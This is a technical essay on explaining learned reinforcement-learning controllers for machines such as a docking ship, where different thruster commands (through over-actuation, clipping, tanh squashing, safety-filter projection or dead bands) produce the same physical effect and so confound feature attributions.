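# Explaining learned continuous controllers when different actions have the same physical effect

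## From a controller's command to the machine's movement

A learned continuous controller is a function, usually a neural network, that turns measurements of a machine and its surroundings into numerical commands for motors or thrusters. A training procedure sets the function's parameters, instead of an engineer writing a control law. The commands are continuous because each can take any value in a range, such as a force between −70 and 100 kilonewtons (kN), whereas a program for an Atari game picks from a short list of moves. Nobody can read the reasons for a command from the parameters of such a network, so researchers have developed methods for explaining it. Quite different commands can move a machine in exactly the same way, and this property of the machine, rather than of the network, creates a difficulty for those methods.

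The controllers discussed here come from reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. At each time step the machine is in some *state*, and the controller receives a list of numbers describing it, the *input features*. The *policy* is the learned function that maps these inputs to an *action*, the vector of numbers output at that step. Each single number in the vector is a command. The machine moves into a new state, and a function written by the designers scores the step with a number, the *reward*. Training adjusts the policy so as to raise the expected *return*, which Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, write as

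$$g_t=\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k r_{t+k+1},$$

where *r* is the reward and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards that come later. A deterministic policy gives one action per state. A stochastic policy gives a probability distribution, often a Gaussian, from which the software draws an action.

### The docking vessel

In *Explaining a Deep Reinforcement Learning Docking Agent Using Linear Model Trees*, Gjærum, Strümke and colleagues (2021) studied a simulated ship that steers itself to a berth in a model of Trondheim harbour from up to 400 metres away. The ship has two azimuth thrusters at the stern, which can swivel, and a tunnel thruster in the bow, which pushes only sideways. The policy takes nine inputs and outputs five commands, which act on the hull through three quantities.

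| | Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | $\tilde{x}, \tilde{y}$ | distance to the berth, along and across the ship |
| | $\tilde{\psi}$ | difference between the actual heading and the heading wanted at the berth |
| | $u, v, r$ | forward speed, sideways speed, turning rate |
| | $l$ | whether the ship has touched an obstacle (yes or no) |
| | $d_{obs}, \tilde{\psi}_{obs}$ | distance and direction of the nearest obstacle |
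| Commands | $f_1, f_2$ | force of the two stern thrusters, −70 to 100 kN each |
| | $\alpha_1, \alpha_2$ | angle of the two stern thrusters, −90 to 90 degrees each |
| | $f_3$ | force of the tunnel thruster, −50 to 50 kN |
| Result | $F_x, F_y, T$ | forward force, sideways force, turning moment |

The network has two hidden layers of 400 units and roughly 166,000 parameters. It was trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard method that keeps each policy update small, and training converged after about 6 million steps. The reward rises as the ship nears the berth and, once the ship is close, as it turns to the correct heading. The reward falls steeply near obstacles and on contact with them. Every term depends on the ship's position and heading, not on the commands, so two actions that lead to the same next state earn the same reward.

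The force equations are short:

$$F_x=\sum_{i=1}^{3} f_i\cos\alpha_i,\qquad F_y=\sum_{i=1}^{3} f_i\sin\alpha_i,\qquad T=\sum_{i=1}^{3} f_i\,(l_{ix}\sin\alpha_i-l_{iy}\cos\alpha_i).$$

Here $l_{ix}$ and $l_{iy}$ give the position of thruster *i* on the hull, and the tunnel thruster's angle stays at 90 degrees. The simulator then computes the next velocity as

$$\nu_{t+1}=\nu_t+h\,M^{-1}(\tau-D\nu_t),$$

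with $\tau=(F_x,F_y,T)$, time step *h*, mass matrix *M* and damping matrix *D*. The five commands enter the ship's motion nowhere else. The physical result of an action in a given state, whether one measures it as the net force or as the next state, is its *effect*, and the function from actions to effects is the *effect map*.

### Where several values become one

The output of a network's last layer can pass through a squashing or clipping function, a safety filter and an actuator, whose force is then added to the other forces on the hull. At any of these steps, different values can produce the same result.

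Actuators have limits and a network's raw output does not, so the output is clipped or squashed to fit. Clipping replaces any value beyond a limit with the limit itself, so with limits of −1 and 1, raw outputs of 1.3 and 7 both become 1. *Clipped Action Policy Gradient* (2018) points out that training usually ignores this step. The common alternative is the hyperbolic tangent, tanh, which smoothly maps all real numbers into the interval between −1 and 1; the docking network ends in a tanh. Different inputs to tanh always give different outputs, but in practice the differences are negligible when the inputs are large. *Efficient On-policy Visual-RL via Stochastic Decoupled Policy Gradient* (2026) notes that tanh(3), tanh(4) and tanh(5) all lie between 0.995 and 1. On a stern thruster with a range of 170 kN, and assuming a linear rescaling, raw outputs of 3 and 5 differ by about 0.4 kN. The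 slope of tanh also approaches zero for large inputs. At an output of *a* the slope is 1 − *a*², which *Unthrottling the Tanh Jacobian in SAC* (2026) gives as 0.19 for *a* = 0.9 and 0.02 for *a* = 0.99. Any gradient-based explanation has to include this slope as a factor.

How much this matters depends on how often a policy works near its limits, which varies widely among the measured cases. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where Entropy Is Measured Matters*, trained a simulated body to walk with 80 muscles, each taking a command between 0 and 1. About 89% of the executed commands lay within 0.05 of a limit. The random noise that PPO adds during training could have caused some of this, but when they set the noise to zero, 82% of the mean outputs still fell outside the permitted interval. For those outputs, the muscle receives the same command however far the output exceeds the limit. A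 policy for 14 motors on the same skeleton came near a limit in only about 10% of its commands. *Beyond Distributions* (2025) reports that 46.4% of the samples from a policy trained with soft actor-critic, another standard algorithm, fell where the slope of tanh is below 0.05. Gjærum and colleagues give no such count for the docking policy.

A *safety filter* replaces an unsafe action with a safe one before the machine executes it. In the version that Markgraf and colleagues analyse, the filter solves a small optimisation problem at every step to find the safe action closest to the policy's output. If the safe limit for a thruster near a quay is 40 kN, for example, commands of 60 and 90 kN both become 40 kN. When an action consists of several commands, the filter moves all unsafe actions that lie straight out from the same point on the boundary of the safe set to that point. Markgraf and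 colleagues call this *action aliasing* and note that the merged actions earn the same reward however far from safety they were. The docking policy uses penalties in its reward instead of a filter.

Whether such merging happens before or after "the action" is partly a matter of convention. Markgraf and colleagues compare treating the filter as part of the policy with treating it as part of the environment. *Expected Policy Gradients for Reinforcement Learning* (2018) treats clipping as a property of the environment, which leaves the policy free to output any number. If the action is whatever the policy outputs, the docking ship's action comes after the tanh, while the action of He and colleagues' walking policy comes before the simulator's clipping. An explanation of "the action" therefore explains different things in the two systems.

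Actuators add further limits. The simplest is *saturation*, where increasing a command beyond some point has no effect. Limits on how fast an actuator moves can also make different commands have the same effect. In *Autonomous docking using direct optimal control*, Martinsen, Lekkas and Gros (2019) modelled a supply ship with the same arrangement of thrusters, but steered it by numerical optimisation instead of a learned policy. They limited its stern thrusters to one revolution in 30 seconds, or 12 degrees per second. If such a thruster starts out pointing straight ahead, commanded angles of 40 and 80 degrees would both leave it at 12 degrees after one second. Gjærum and colleagues' force equations omit this delay and use the commanded angle as the actual angle.

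In the docking example, summing the forces merges the most commands. It reduces five commands to three quantities, so the ship is *over-actuated*, meaning that it has more independent commands than physical quantities to control. Gjærum and colleagues state that many combinations of forces and angles give the same total force and moment, and that a thruster's angle has no effect when its force is zero. Their equations also give the following example if the stern thrusters sit symmetrically about the centre line, as they do in Martinsen and colleagues' model. If both thrusters push straight ahead with 50 kN, the total forward force is 100 kN. It is still 100 kN if one turns 60 degrees to port, the other turns 60 degrees to starboard, and both increase their force to 100 kN. The sideways forces cancel, and so do the moments. The ship therefore moves exactly as before, even though four of the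 five commands have changed by a large amount and each stern thruster produces twice the force.

The same thing happens in current systems with fixed thrusters. In *A Unified Dynamics Framework for Reinforcement Learning and Classical Control*, Chin, Venkateshkumar and Zhang (2026) trained five kinds of policy to fly a simulated underwater vehicle along a pipeline. Each policy outputs eight commands through a tanh, the simulator scales them to at most 40 newtons per thruster, and a six-by-eight matrix converts the eight thruster forces into three forces and three moments on the vehicle. In every row of the printed matrix, the entries for the four horizontal thrusters add up to zero, as do those for the four vertical thrusters. Raising all four horizontal commands by the same amount therefore leaves all six quantities unchanged, as long as none of the commands reaches its limit. A direction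 like this, in which the action can change without changing the effect, is a *null direction*.

In the docking model, two different net forces always give different next velocities because the mass matrix has an inverse. Different actions in the same state can therefore have the same effect only if they produce the same net force. Different actions that have the same effect in the same state are called *equivalent actions*.

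*Control allocation* solves the same equations in reverse. It starts from a desired net force and moment and looks for thruster settings that produce them. Because many settings do, it needs a further rule to choose among them. A classical controller often has a separate allocation step with an explicit rule. In the docking policy, the network determines the force and moment and allocates them in one step, and whatever rule it follows is implicit in its parameters.

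### Four families of explanation

*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers published up to 2024 and sorts them by what they explain (a whole policy, a sequence of steps or a single action) and how they explain it. Four families of methods matter for continuous controllers.

*Feature attribution* divides the credit for an output among the inputs. The simplest kind uses the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when one input changes slightly. Saulières counts 54 works on feature importance for single actions, of which 32 produce heat maps over images and 13 use SHAP, a family of approximations to Shapley values.

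Integrated gradients start from a baseline input $x'$ that carries no information, such as all zeros, and add up the gradient along the straight line from there to the actual input $x$. For an output *f*, input *i* receives

$$\mathrm{IG}_i=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigl(x'+t(x-x')\bigr)\,dt,$$

and the shares of all inputs add up to $f(x)-f(x')$.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. The inputs are the players. Let $v(S)$ be the output one would expect knowing only the inputs in the set *S*. The share of input *i* is the change that its arrival makes to *v*, averaged over all orders in which the *n* inputs could arrive:

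$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr].$$

For the docking ship's nine inputs, that means 512 sets per command, and larger problems need approximations. Gjærum, Rørvik and Lekkas (2021), in *Approximating a deep reinforcement learning docking agent using linear model trees*, object that SHAP is slow for real-time use and assumes independent inputs, which robots seldom have. Both formulas take a single number as the output, so a user who applies them to each of the docking policy's commands gets five separate divisions of credit, one of them for the angle of a thruster that may be producing no force.

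*Counterfactual* explanations show why a policy chose one action rather than another by finding a state close to the current one in which it would have acted differently. Saulières found only five works that do this for single actions. A change of action is easy to identify when the policy chooses from a list of discrete moves, but with continuous commands someone has to decide how large a change counts and which quantity to measure it in.

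A *surrogate policy* is a simpler model, such as a decision tree, that imitates the original network closely enough for people to read it instead. Its *fidelity* is how closely it matches the original on a stated measure. Saulières lists 34 works that use surrogate policies, half of them with decision trees. The surrogate in the docking studies is a tree with a linear formula at the end of each branch, and the coefficients of these formulas also provide feature attributions.

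Explanations by *expected outcome* justify an action by the future state, reward or sequence of further steps expected to follow from it. In *reward decomposition*, for example, the designers split the reward into parts with a plain meaning, and the explanation compares two actions by how much of each part they are expected to bring. This group has 31 works, fewer than feature importance.

### Command or movement

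Explanations based on expected outcomes concern the resulting state or reward, while the other three families usually concern the policy's output. This difference matters little when every action has its own effect, because explaining the command also explains the movement. On the docking ship, explaining the command may not explain the movement. For example, an attribution for the angle $\alpha_1$ may give most of the credit to the distance from the nearest obstacle, but if the policy offsets the change in that angle with its other commands, the obstacle has not influenced where the ship goes. Gjærum and colleagues note a trade-off in their own design, in which direct control of the thrusters leaves the policy free to find new strategies but makes the purpose of a given action harder to recognise.

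Both kinds of explanation are useful. A developer looking for a fault in the network needs to know where the commands come from. So does anyone concerned with fuel or wear, since the thrusters in the worked case above did twice the work for the same motion. A seafarer judging whether the ship will hit the quay needs an explanation of the motion. Anyone using an explanation method has to choose whether to explain the command or the movement before the method can assign credit.

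## When two actions count as the same

Let *f* be the function that gives the next state, so that taking action *a* in state *s* leads to *f*(*s*, *a*). The *equivalence class* of *a* in *s* is the set of all actions that lead to the same next state:

$$[a]_s=\{\,b:\ f(s,b)=f(s,a)\,\}.$$

Baram, Tennenholtz and Mannor (2021), in *Action Redundancy in Reinforcement Learning*, state the same condition, although their set excludes *a* itself, and they use the condition to build a training score. In a given state, each action belongs to exactly one class. If no two actions have the same effect, every class contains a single action.

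The subscript *s* shows that equivalence depends on the state: two actions can be equivalent in one state and not in another. In the docking simulator, the net force depends only on the commands, so the classes are the same wherever the ship is. In aircraft, however, the effect of a control surface changes with airspeed and with the angle at which the aircraft meets the air, as Demir, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) point out in *An integrated interpretable control effectiveness learning and nonlinear control allocation methodology*. On turboprops with propellers ahead of the wing, it also changes with the air blown back by the propellers. In an invented example, if two surfaces each produce one unit of rolling moment per degree, deflections of (5°, 5°) and (10°, 0°) both produce 10 units. If air from a propeller doubles the effect of the second surface, (5°, 5°) produces 15 units while (10°,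 0°) still produces 10, so the two settings are no longer equivalent.

When wind, waves or faulty actuators make the next state uncertain, two actions are equivalent if they lead to the same probability distribution over next states. Having the same average effect is not enough. The previous section described two settings that push the docking ship forward with 100 kN. In one, the stern thrusters point straight ahead at 50 kN each, and in the other they point 60 degrees outwards at 100 kN each. If the force of each thruster has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 2%, the total forward force has a standard deviation of 1.4 kN in both settings. The sideways force has no error when the thrusters point straight ahead, but it has a standard deviation of 2.4 kN when they are turned outwards. The two settings are equivalent in the simulator, which has no such errors, but they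 would not be on a ship with imperfect thrusters.

### What the state includes

The state in the docking simulator consists of the ship's position, heading and velocities. It doesn't include fuel level, motor temperature or bearing wear, so actions that differ only in their effects on these count as the same. Adding a variable to the state can make such actions count as different. An ideal propeller on a stationary ship needs power proportional to thrust^1.5, so the thrusters in the outward setting use about 2.8 times as much power as the ones pointing ahead. If the state includes battery charge, the two settings lead to different next states. Demir and colleagues list other ways aircraft settings with equal forces can differ, including noise, how fast the control surfaces have to move, and visibility to radar and infrared sensors. Engineers build in spare actuators partly to be able to choose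 between such settings.

The state can also include the actuators' positions. Gjærum and colleagues don't need this variable because their simulated thrusters turn instantly. In Martinsen and colleagues' model, thrusters turn at most 12 degrees per second. Two identical ships with this limit can have the same net forward force of 100 kN, one with its two stern thrusters pointing straight ahead at 50 kN each and the other with them pointing 60 degrees outwards at 100 kN each. If every thruster is then commanded to "50 kN, straight ahead", nothing changes on the first ship. On the second, the thrusters are still 48 degrees outwards after one second, and if their force adjusts immediately, they push forward with a total of 67 kN. The ships therefore move differently one step later, even though the two original settings produced the same net force.

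A harder case arises when the state includes the previous command, as it often does in robotics. In a set of walking tasks in *Efficient On-policy Visual-RL via Stochastic Decoupled Policy Gradient*, the state that goes to the critic, a second network that estimates returns during training, contains the previous action along with joint positions and velocities. If *p* is the physical part of the next state, then

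$$f(s,a)=\bigl(p(s,a),\,a\bigr),$$

and two different actions can never lead to the same next state, because the next state contains a copy of the action. Every class then shrinks to a single action, even if the robot moves identically.

The effect of this copy of the previous action depends on which component receives it. When the policy in those tasks learns from vision, it receives only camera images, so the copy cannot change what the robot does next. A policy that does receive its previous command may respond to it, and then two actions with the same physical result can lead to different movements one step later. It therefore makes sense to define the classes by the physical variables alone and to state separately whether the policy has access to its earlier commands.

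The definition also leaves out the reward. Designers sometimes make the reward depend on the action, for example to keep a policy from producing values far outside the permitted range. *Clipped Action Policy Gradient* treats this case separately. In the walking tasks just mentioned, the reward for the one-legged Hopper falls by 0.1 times the squared size of the action, while the reward for the four-legged Ant has no such term. Two actions that lead to the same next state can therefore earn different rewards on Hopper. A definition that also required equal rewards would be better for some purposes in training, but the next state is enough for explaining how a machine moves.

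### How far ahead and how closely to compare

The docking simulator computes the next position from the current velocity:

$$\eta_{t+1}=\eta_t+h\,R(\psi_t)\,\nu_t,$$

where η is the position and heading, ν the velocity, *h* the time step, and *R* a matrix that converts the ship's own directions into those of the map. The thruster force does not appear in this equation. A command given at time *t* changes the velocity at *t* + 1 and the position only at *t* + 2. Anyone who compared positions one step ahead would find that all actions are equivalent, including full ahead and full astern.

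Comparing one step is enough if the comparison covers the complete state and the policy responds only to that state, because two actions that lead to the same complete state then lead to the same future. A longer horizon is needed when the comparison leaves out part of the state, such as the velocity here or the thruster angles for the two ships.

Comparing outcomes further ahead can also make actions with different effects count as the same. An episode in the docking simulator lasts up to 2,500 steps, and a good policy corrects for a poor early command. If all that matters is whether the ship ends up at the berth, almost any single command near the start is equivalent to almost any other. This reflects the policy's robustness, but it does little to explain why the ship is moving to port.

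A tolerance is necessary because computed or measured states are seldom exactly equal. The usual choice is to treat *a* and *b* as equivalent if

$$\lVert f(s,a)-f(s,b)\rVert\le\varepsilon.$$

The state mixes metres, radians and metres per second, so someone has to choose how much weight each gets in this distance. Baram and colleagues name this as one of two practical obstacles; the other is that *f* is usually unknown. They avoid both by training a model to estimate which action led from one state to the next. If the policy gives every action a nonzero probability, *b* is equivalent to *a* exactly when *b* could have produced the transition that *a* produced. But a trained model rarely outputs a probability of exactly zero, so a cut-off is still needed in practice, and one of their two algorithms takes one as a setting.

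With a tolerance, the classes can overlap. If three actions have net forces of 99.0, 99.8 and 100.6 kN and the tolerance is 1 kN, the middle action is equivalent to each of the others, but those two differ by 1.6 kN and are not equivalent. One remedy is to compare all actions with a single reference action. Another is to round every effect to the nearest kilonewton and compare the rounded values. Rounding gives classes that don't overlap, but it puts 99.4 and 99.6 kN in different classes.

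The acceptable tolerance depends on the time horizon. The previous section mentioned two raw network outputs, 3 and 5, whose forces on a stern thruster differ by about 0.4 kN. Suppose the ship weighs 6,000 tonnes, the difference persists, and neither water resistance nor the policy counteracts it. The ship is then 12 cm out of place after one minute and 3 metres after five. A 3-metre error may be harmless in open water, but it matters beside a quay.

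In closed loop, the policy reacts to the deviation and can shrink or enlarge it. If one step of the controller and machine together multiplies any small difference by at most *L*, a difference of ε is at most $L^k\varepsilon$ after *k* further steps. After 100 steps, this bound is 0.37ε for *L* = 0.99 and 2.7ε for *L* = 1.01. In the second case, the bound becomes too large to be useful over a full docking episode. Gjærum and colleagues do not report a value of *L* for their policy, so nobody can yet say which one-step tolerance would guarantee nearly the same path for the docking ship.

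### Over-actuation

Classes of equivalent actions have different shapes, which determine how the actions can safely be used. The simplest shape arises when the net forces and moments $\tau$ are a linear function of the commands $u$, so that $\tau=Bu$. Each entry of the matrix *B* gives the change in one force or moment per unit of one command. Null directions are the vectors *d* with *Bd* = 0, and an action *a* is equivalent to every action *a* + *d* that respects the actuator limits. The number of independent null directions is the number of commands minus the number of independent quantities they produce. Demir and colleagues test their method on a simulated fighter aircraft whose allocator uses seven control surfaces to match three rates of rotation, which leaves at least four independent null directions in the linear approximation. Settings that rotate the aircraft identically can still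 produce different amounts of drag, so they are equivalent for the rotation but not for the whole flight path.

The docking ship gives a small example. Let one stern thruster point to +90 degrees and the other to −90 degrees, so that they push sideways against each other, and keep these angles constant. If the stern thrusters sit a distance *L* behind the ship's centre and the bow thruster a distance ℓ ahead of it, the force equations reduce to

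$$\begin{pmatrix}F_y\\T\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&-1&1\\-L&L&\ell\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}f_1\\f_2\\f_3\end{pmatrix}.$$

Three commands produce two quantities, and the null direction is (1, 1, 0), so increasing both stern thrusters' forces by the same amount has no effect on the ship. The actions (20, 20, 10) and (80, 80, 10), in kilonewtons, both move the ship exactly as the bow thruster alone would at 10 kN. Because each stern thruster has a range of −70 to 100 kN, the class containing these two actions is the line segment from (−70, −70, 10) to (100, 100, 10).

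Any action splits into a part that produces the force and a part along the null directions. For example,

$$(80,\,20,\,10)=(30,\,-30,\,10)+(50,\,50,\,0).$$

The ship responds only to (30, −30, 10). In general, the two parts are $B^{+}Ba$ and $(I-B^{+}B)a$, where $B^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of *B*. Control allocation uses the same split in reverse. Demir and colleagues describe methods that first find any setting that produces the required force, then add a null component to it, for example to save power.

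Null directions can involve every actuator at once. If the stern thrusters can also turn, each has a forward and a sideways force. With the bow thruster, this makes five components for three quantities, and hence two null directions. One is the sideways push already described. For the other, assume that the stern thrusters sit 35 metres behind the centre and 3 metres to either side, and the bow thruster 25 metres ahead. If the port thruster pushes forward with 50 kN more and the starboard thruster with 50 kN less, they turn the bow to starboard with a moment of 300 kilonewton-metres. A bow thruster force of 5 kN to port and a stern force of 5 kN to starboard cancel this moment exactly. The forces from all three thrusters have changed, but the ship's motion stays the same. An earlier docking paper by Gjærum and colleagues describes the ship as fully actuated, which is correct in that it can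 produce forward force, sideways force and moment independently. A ship can be both fully actuated in this sense and over-actuated.

### Clipping, squashing and dead bands

Clipping produces a different kind of class. For a thruster with a limit of 50 kN, all commands of 50 kN or more form one class, and every command strictly between the limits is in a class of its own. When an action consists of several commands, each is clipped separately, so (70, 20) is equivalent to (90, 20) but not to (70, 30). *Clipped Action Policy Gradient* allows the limits to depend on the state, so the classes can change as the machine moves.

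No two inputs to the tanh function give exactly the same output, so its classes come from the tolerance. On the bow thruster, raw outputs of 3 and 4 give 49.75 and 49.97 kN. If a difference of 0.5 kN from full thrust does not matter, all raw outputs above 2.65 belong to the same class. Near zero, thrust changes at about 50 kN per unit of raw output, so the same tolerance covers a raw difference of only 0.01. The distance between two raw outputs is therefore not a consistent measure of the difference in thrust.

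Rounding can make approximately equal actions exactly equal. In 32-bit arithmetic, tanh gives exactly 1 for inputs above about 9. The software in *Efficient On-policy Visual-RL via Stochastic Decoupled Policy Gradient* clips the raw output before applying tanh, because large values would otherwise leave random exploration with little effect during training. As a side effect, all raw outputs beyond the clipping point become exactly equivalent.

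A *dead band* is a range of small commands to which an actuator does not respond, for example because of friction. If a thruster produces no force below 2 kN in either direction, all commands from −2 to 2 kN form one class. Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft that researchers often use as a test problem, has dead bands in its engine commands. A dead band is in the middle of the command range, so a policy can produce many equivalent actions without ever coming near the limits of that range.

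### Projection by a safety filter

In symbols, the closest-point filter of Markgraf and colleagues is

$$\Phi(s,a)=\arg\min_{b\ \text{safe in}\ s}\ \tfrac12\lVert b-a\rVert^2 .$$

Markgraf and colleagues assume that the safe set is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two safe actions contains only safe actions. There is then always exactly one closest safe action, and they can describe action aliasing exactly by stating which unsafe actions end up at which safe one. Let *b* be a point on the boundary of the safe set. The *normal cone* at *b* is

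$$N(b)=\{\,n:\ n^{\top}(c-b)\le 0\ \text{ for every safe action } c\,\}.$$

A vector in this cone points out of the safe set, at an angle of at least 90 degrees to every line from *b* to another safe action. The filter maps every unsafe action *b* + ζ*n*, with *n* in the cone and ζ > 0, to *b*. The class also contains *b*, since the filter does not change safe actions.

Suppose that the two stern thrusters both point ahead and may not exceed 60 kN together near a quay. The policy outputs (50, 30), which is 20 kN too much, so the filter takes 10 kN from each thruster to reach the closest safe action, (40, 20). The output (70, 50) is 60 kN too much, and the filter takes 30 kN from each, which again gives (40, 20). These two outputs therefore belong to the same class. The output (60, 20) belongs to a different class because it becomes (50, 10). The safe actions (40, 20) and (50, 10) have the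 same forward force, but they turn the ship by different amounts because the thrusters sit on either side of the centre line.

For unsafe actions in this example, the derivative of the filter is the matrix

$$\frac{\partial\Phi}{\partial a}=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&-0.5\\-0.5&0.5\end{pmatrix}.$$

Outside the safe set, raising both commands by the same amount has no effect, so (1, 1) is a null direction there. The filter preserves any change that raises one command and lowers the other by the same amount. Inside the safe set, (1, 1) is not a null direction. For example, raising the action from (20, 10) to (25, 15) adds 10 kN of forward force.

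The cone is wider at a corner of the safe set. If each thruster has its own limit of 40 kN instead of a shared one, the filter does the same as clipping. It turns every action in which both commands exceed 40 kN into (40, 40), including (60, 45) and (50, 90), so small changes in either command have no effect.

The safe set depends on the state, so these classes do too. In open water, (50, 30) and (70, 50) may both be safe, and they then push with different forces, 80 and 120 kN. Markgraf and colleagues also prove that all actions in such a class have the same expected return. This no longer holds if the designers subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the filter intervenes. A common penalty is proportional to the squared distance between the policy's output and the safe action that replaces it. That squared distance is 200 for (50, 30) and 1,800 for (70, 50), so the two outputs earn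 different rewards even though they move the ship identically.

### Sign and angle

A thruster that can both swivel and reverse has two ways of pushing a ship sideways in the same direction. In the equations of Gjærum and colleagues, a force *f* at angle α pushes the ship forward with *f* cos α and sideways with *f* sin α. Forces of 50 kN at +90 degrees and −50 kN at −90 degrees therefore both push it sideways with 50 kN in the same direction. They also produce the same moment, since they act at the same place on the hull. This equivalence assumes an ideal thruster, because a real propeller usually pushes less effectively in reverse. The docking ship's thrust range is also uneven, from −70 to 100 kN, so a sideways push of 80 kN at +90 degrees has no counterpart in reverse.

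Because the angle is limited to between −90 and 90 degrees, this duplication occurs only for thrust exactly to the side. In any other direction, reversing the thrust would require an angle outside the permitted range. For this one thruster, each such class consists of two points at opposite ends of the range of angles, with no equivalent action between them.

This has a consequence for anyone who searches for equivalent actions with gradients. The derivative of the thruster's force with respect to its two commands is

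$$\begin{pmatrix}\cos\alpha&-f\sin\alpha\\ \sin\alpha&f\cos\alpha\end{pmatrix},$$

and its determinant is *f*. As long as *f* is not zero, every small change to the thruster's two commands changes its force. At 50 kN and +90 degrees there is thus no null direction for this thruster, and a method that looks only at small changes will not find the equivalent setting at −90 degrees.

At zero force the determinant is zero and the angle becomes a null direction, so all angles from −90 to 90 degrees form one class. With a tolerance, the same applies near zero force. For example, turning a thruster at 0.4 kN can change the force on the ship by at most 0.8 kN, so its angle makes no difference if the tolerance is 1 kN.

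### Averages of equivalent actions

Many methods average actions. For example, a model trained on examples to minimise squared error predicts the mean action wherever similar inputs come with different actions. The mean of two equivalent actions may or may not have the same effect as those actions, depending on the shape of their equivalence class.

| Shape | Two equivalent actions | Effect of both | Average | Effect of the average |
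|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposed stern thrusters | (20, 20, 10) and (80, 80, 10) kN | 10 kN sideways at the bow | (50, 50, 10) kN | 10 kN sideways at the bow |
| Clipping at 50 kN | 60 and 90 kN | 50 kN | 75 kN | 50 kN |
| Filter with a shared limit of 60 kN | (50, 30) and (70, 50) kN | (40, 20) kN | (60, 40) kN | (40, 20) kN |
| Sign and angle | 50 kN at +90° and −50 kN at −90° | 50 kN sideways | 0 kN at 0° | no force |

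If the effect map is linear and *Ba* = *Bb*, applying *B* to the average of *a* and *b* gives the same force. Clipping, tanh with a tolerance, and dead bands produce intervals of equivalent actions, and the average of two actions in an interval is also in that interval. A normal cone is convex, so the average of two actions in it leads to the same boundary point. In the last row, no action between the two pushes the ship sideways, so their average switches the thruster off.

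The result for over-actuation holds only if the effect is linear in the numbers being averaged. It is linear in the thruster forces while the angles stay constant, but not in the angles. If the port thruster points 60 degrees to port and the starboard thruster 60 degrees to starboard, each with 100 kN, the ship receives 100 kN of forward thrust. Swapping the two angles gives the same thrust. Averaging the two settings points both thrusters straight ahead, still with 100 kN each, so the ship receives 200 kN.

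The other qualification is that averaging two actions with the same effect can change that effect when clipping and summing are combined, although it does not when either acts alone. Take the opposed stern thrusters again, now with raw outputs that the simulator clips at 100 kN. The raw output (140, 60) is clipped to (100, 60), which leaves a net sideways force of 40 kN from the stern. The raw output (40, 0) gives the same force. Their average, (90, 30), needs no clipping and gives 60 kN. Most real controllers combine several of these steps, so it is safer to compute the effect of an average than to assume it is unchanged.

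### Equal values, equal readings and equal networks

Three other kinds of sameness are easy to confuse with equivalent actions. One is equal value, where an action's value is the expected return after taking it. Equivalent actions have equal values if the reward depends only on the states reached, but actions with equal values need not be equivalent. If an obstacle lies exactly halfway between the ship and the berth, with equal room on both sides, passing it to port has the same value as passing it to starboard, but the ship follows a different path. The docking reward also contains a term that depends only on the straight-line distance to the berth, so this term is the same for a ship 10 metres short of the berth and a ship 10 metres to the side of it. An explanation that treated actions with equal values as the same would hide differences that a seafarer can see from the bridge.

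Different states can also produce the same sensor readings, which roboticists call *perceptual aliasing*. This is the reverse of action aliasing, in which different actions have the same effect. A policy without memory has to output the same action in both states, even if the effects differ. For example, the docking ship's equations of motion use its velocity relative to the water, but none of the policy's nine inputs reports the current. In a harbour with a changing current, the ship could therefore drift differently after identical readings and commands. The two kinds of aliasing can also occur together. If the thrusters turn slowly and the policy has no information about their angles, whether two actions are equivalent may depend on those unmeasured angles.

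Finally, different networks can compute the same policy. Reordering the 400 units in a hidden layer of the docking network, together with their connections, doesn't change any output. The number of possible orders for a single layer has 869 digits. Doubling a unit's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights also leaves the policy unchanged, because each hidden unit outputs either zero or its input. A method that uses only a network's inputs and outputs must therefore explain all these networks in the same way.

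Policies that choose different but equivalent actions give no such assurance. Two policies $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ have the same effect everywhere if

$$f\bigl(s,\pi_1(s)\bigr)=f\bigl(s,\pi_2(s)\bigr)\quad\text{for every state } s.$$

If two policies always choose actions with the same physical effect and start in the same state, they reach the same next state at every step and so follow the same path. Their outputs can still depend on different inputs. For example, we can modify any policy for the ship with opposed stern thrusters by adding 0.1 kN to both stern commands for every metre of distance to the nearest obstacle. As long as no command reaches its limit, the modified policy steers the ship along the same path, but its stern commands now vary with the distance to the obstacle, even if the original policy ignored that distance.

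## Feature attribution for the command and for its effect

When feature attribution explains a command, two controllers that move a machine identically can receive different attributions. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

- Replacing every action of a policy with an equivalent one leaves all of the machine's trajectories unchanged.
- The same replacement can change the attribution of the actions without limit.
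- The attribution of the actions is therefore not a function of how the machine behaves.

This follows from the definitions of equivalent actions and of attribution. How much it matters for controllers trained in practice is unknown. No published study appears to have trained several controllers that move a machine in the same way and compared their attributions.

### Two controllers with the same force

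Suppose a vessel moves along a line and has two thrusters, so that the net force is $F=u_1+u_2$. Its controller receives two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$. Controller A sends the same command to both thrusters. Controller B adds a term that depends on $x_2$ to one command and subtracts it from the other:

$$\text{A: } u_1=u_2=x_1\qquad\qquad \text{B: } u_1=x_1+5x_2,\quad u_2=x_1-5x_2.$$

The terms with $x_2$ cancel, so both controllers produce a net force of $2x_1$ for every input. At $x=(1,1)$, A commands (1, 1) and B commands (6, −4), and both commands apply a net force of 2 to the vessel.

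These commands are linear, so integrated gradients with a baseline of zero give each input an attribution equal to its coefficient times its value. Shapley values give the same result if the inputs are independent and have mean zero.

| Output | Credit to $x_1$ | Credit to $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| A, each command | 1 | 0 |
| B, $u_1$ | 1 | 5 |
| B, $u_2$ | 1 | −5 |
| Net force, A or B | 2 | 0 |

Summing the absolute credits over both commands gives 2 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$ in A. In B, the sums are 2 for $x_1$ and 10 for $x_2$, so $x_2$ receives 83% of the total. Changing $x_2$ never moves the vessel, so someone who took these figures as an explanation of the movement would wrongly conclude that B steers mainly by $x_2$.

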